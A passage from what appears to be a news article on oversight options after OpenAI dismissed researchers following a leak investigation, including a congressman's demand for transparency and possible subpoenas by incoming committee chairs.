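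Legislators can also question OpenAI themselves. Representative Greg Casar called the dismissals "outrageous" and promised to send OpenAI a demand for transparency, which the company could decline to answer. Since then, Democrats have won control of both chambers of Congress starting in January 2027, and Lau and colleagues report that incoming committee leaders have promised to investigate AI companies. A committee chair could subpoena the findings of OpenAI's leak investigation, which the company has not shown to the researchers it dismissed.
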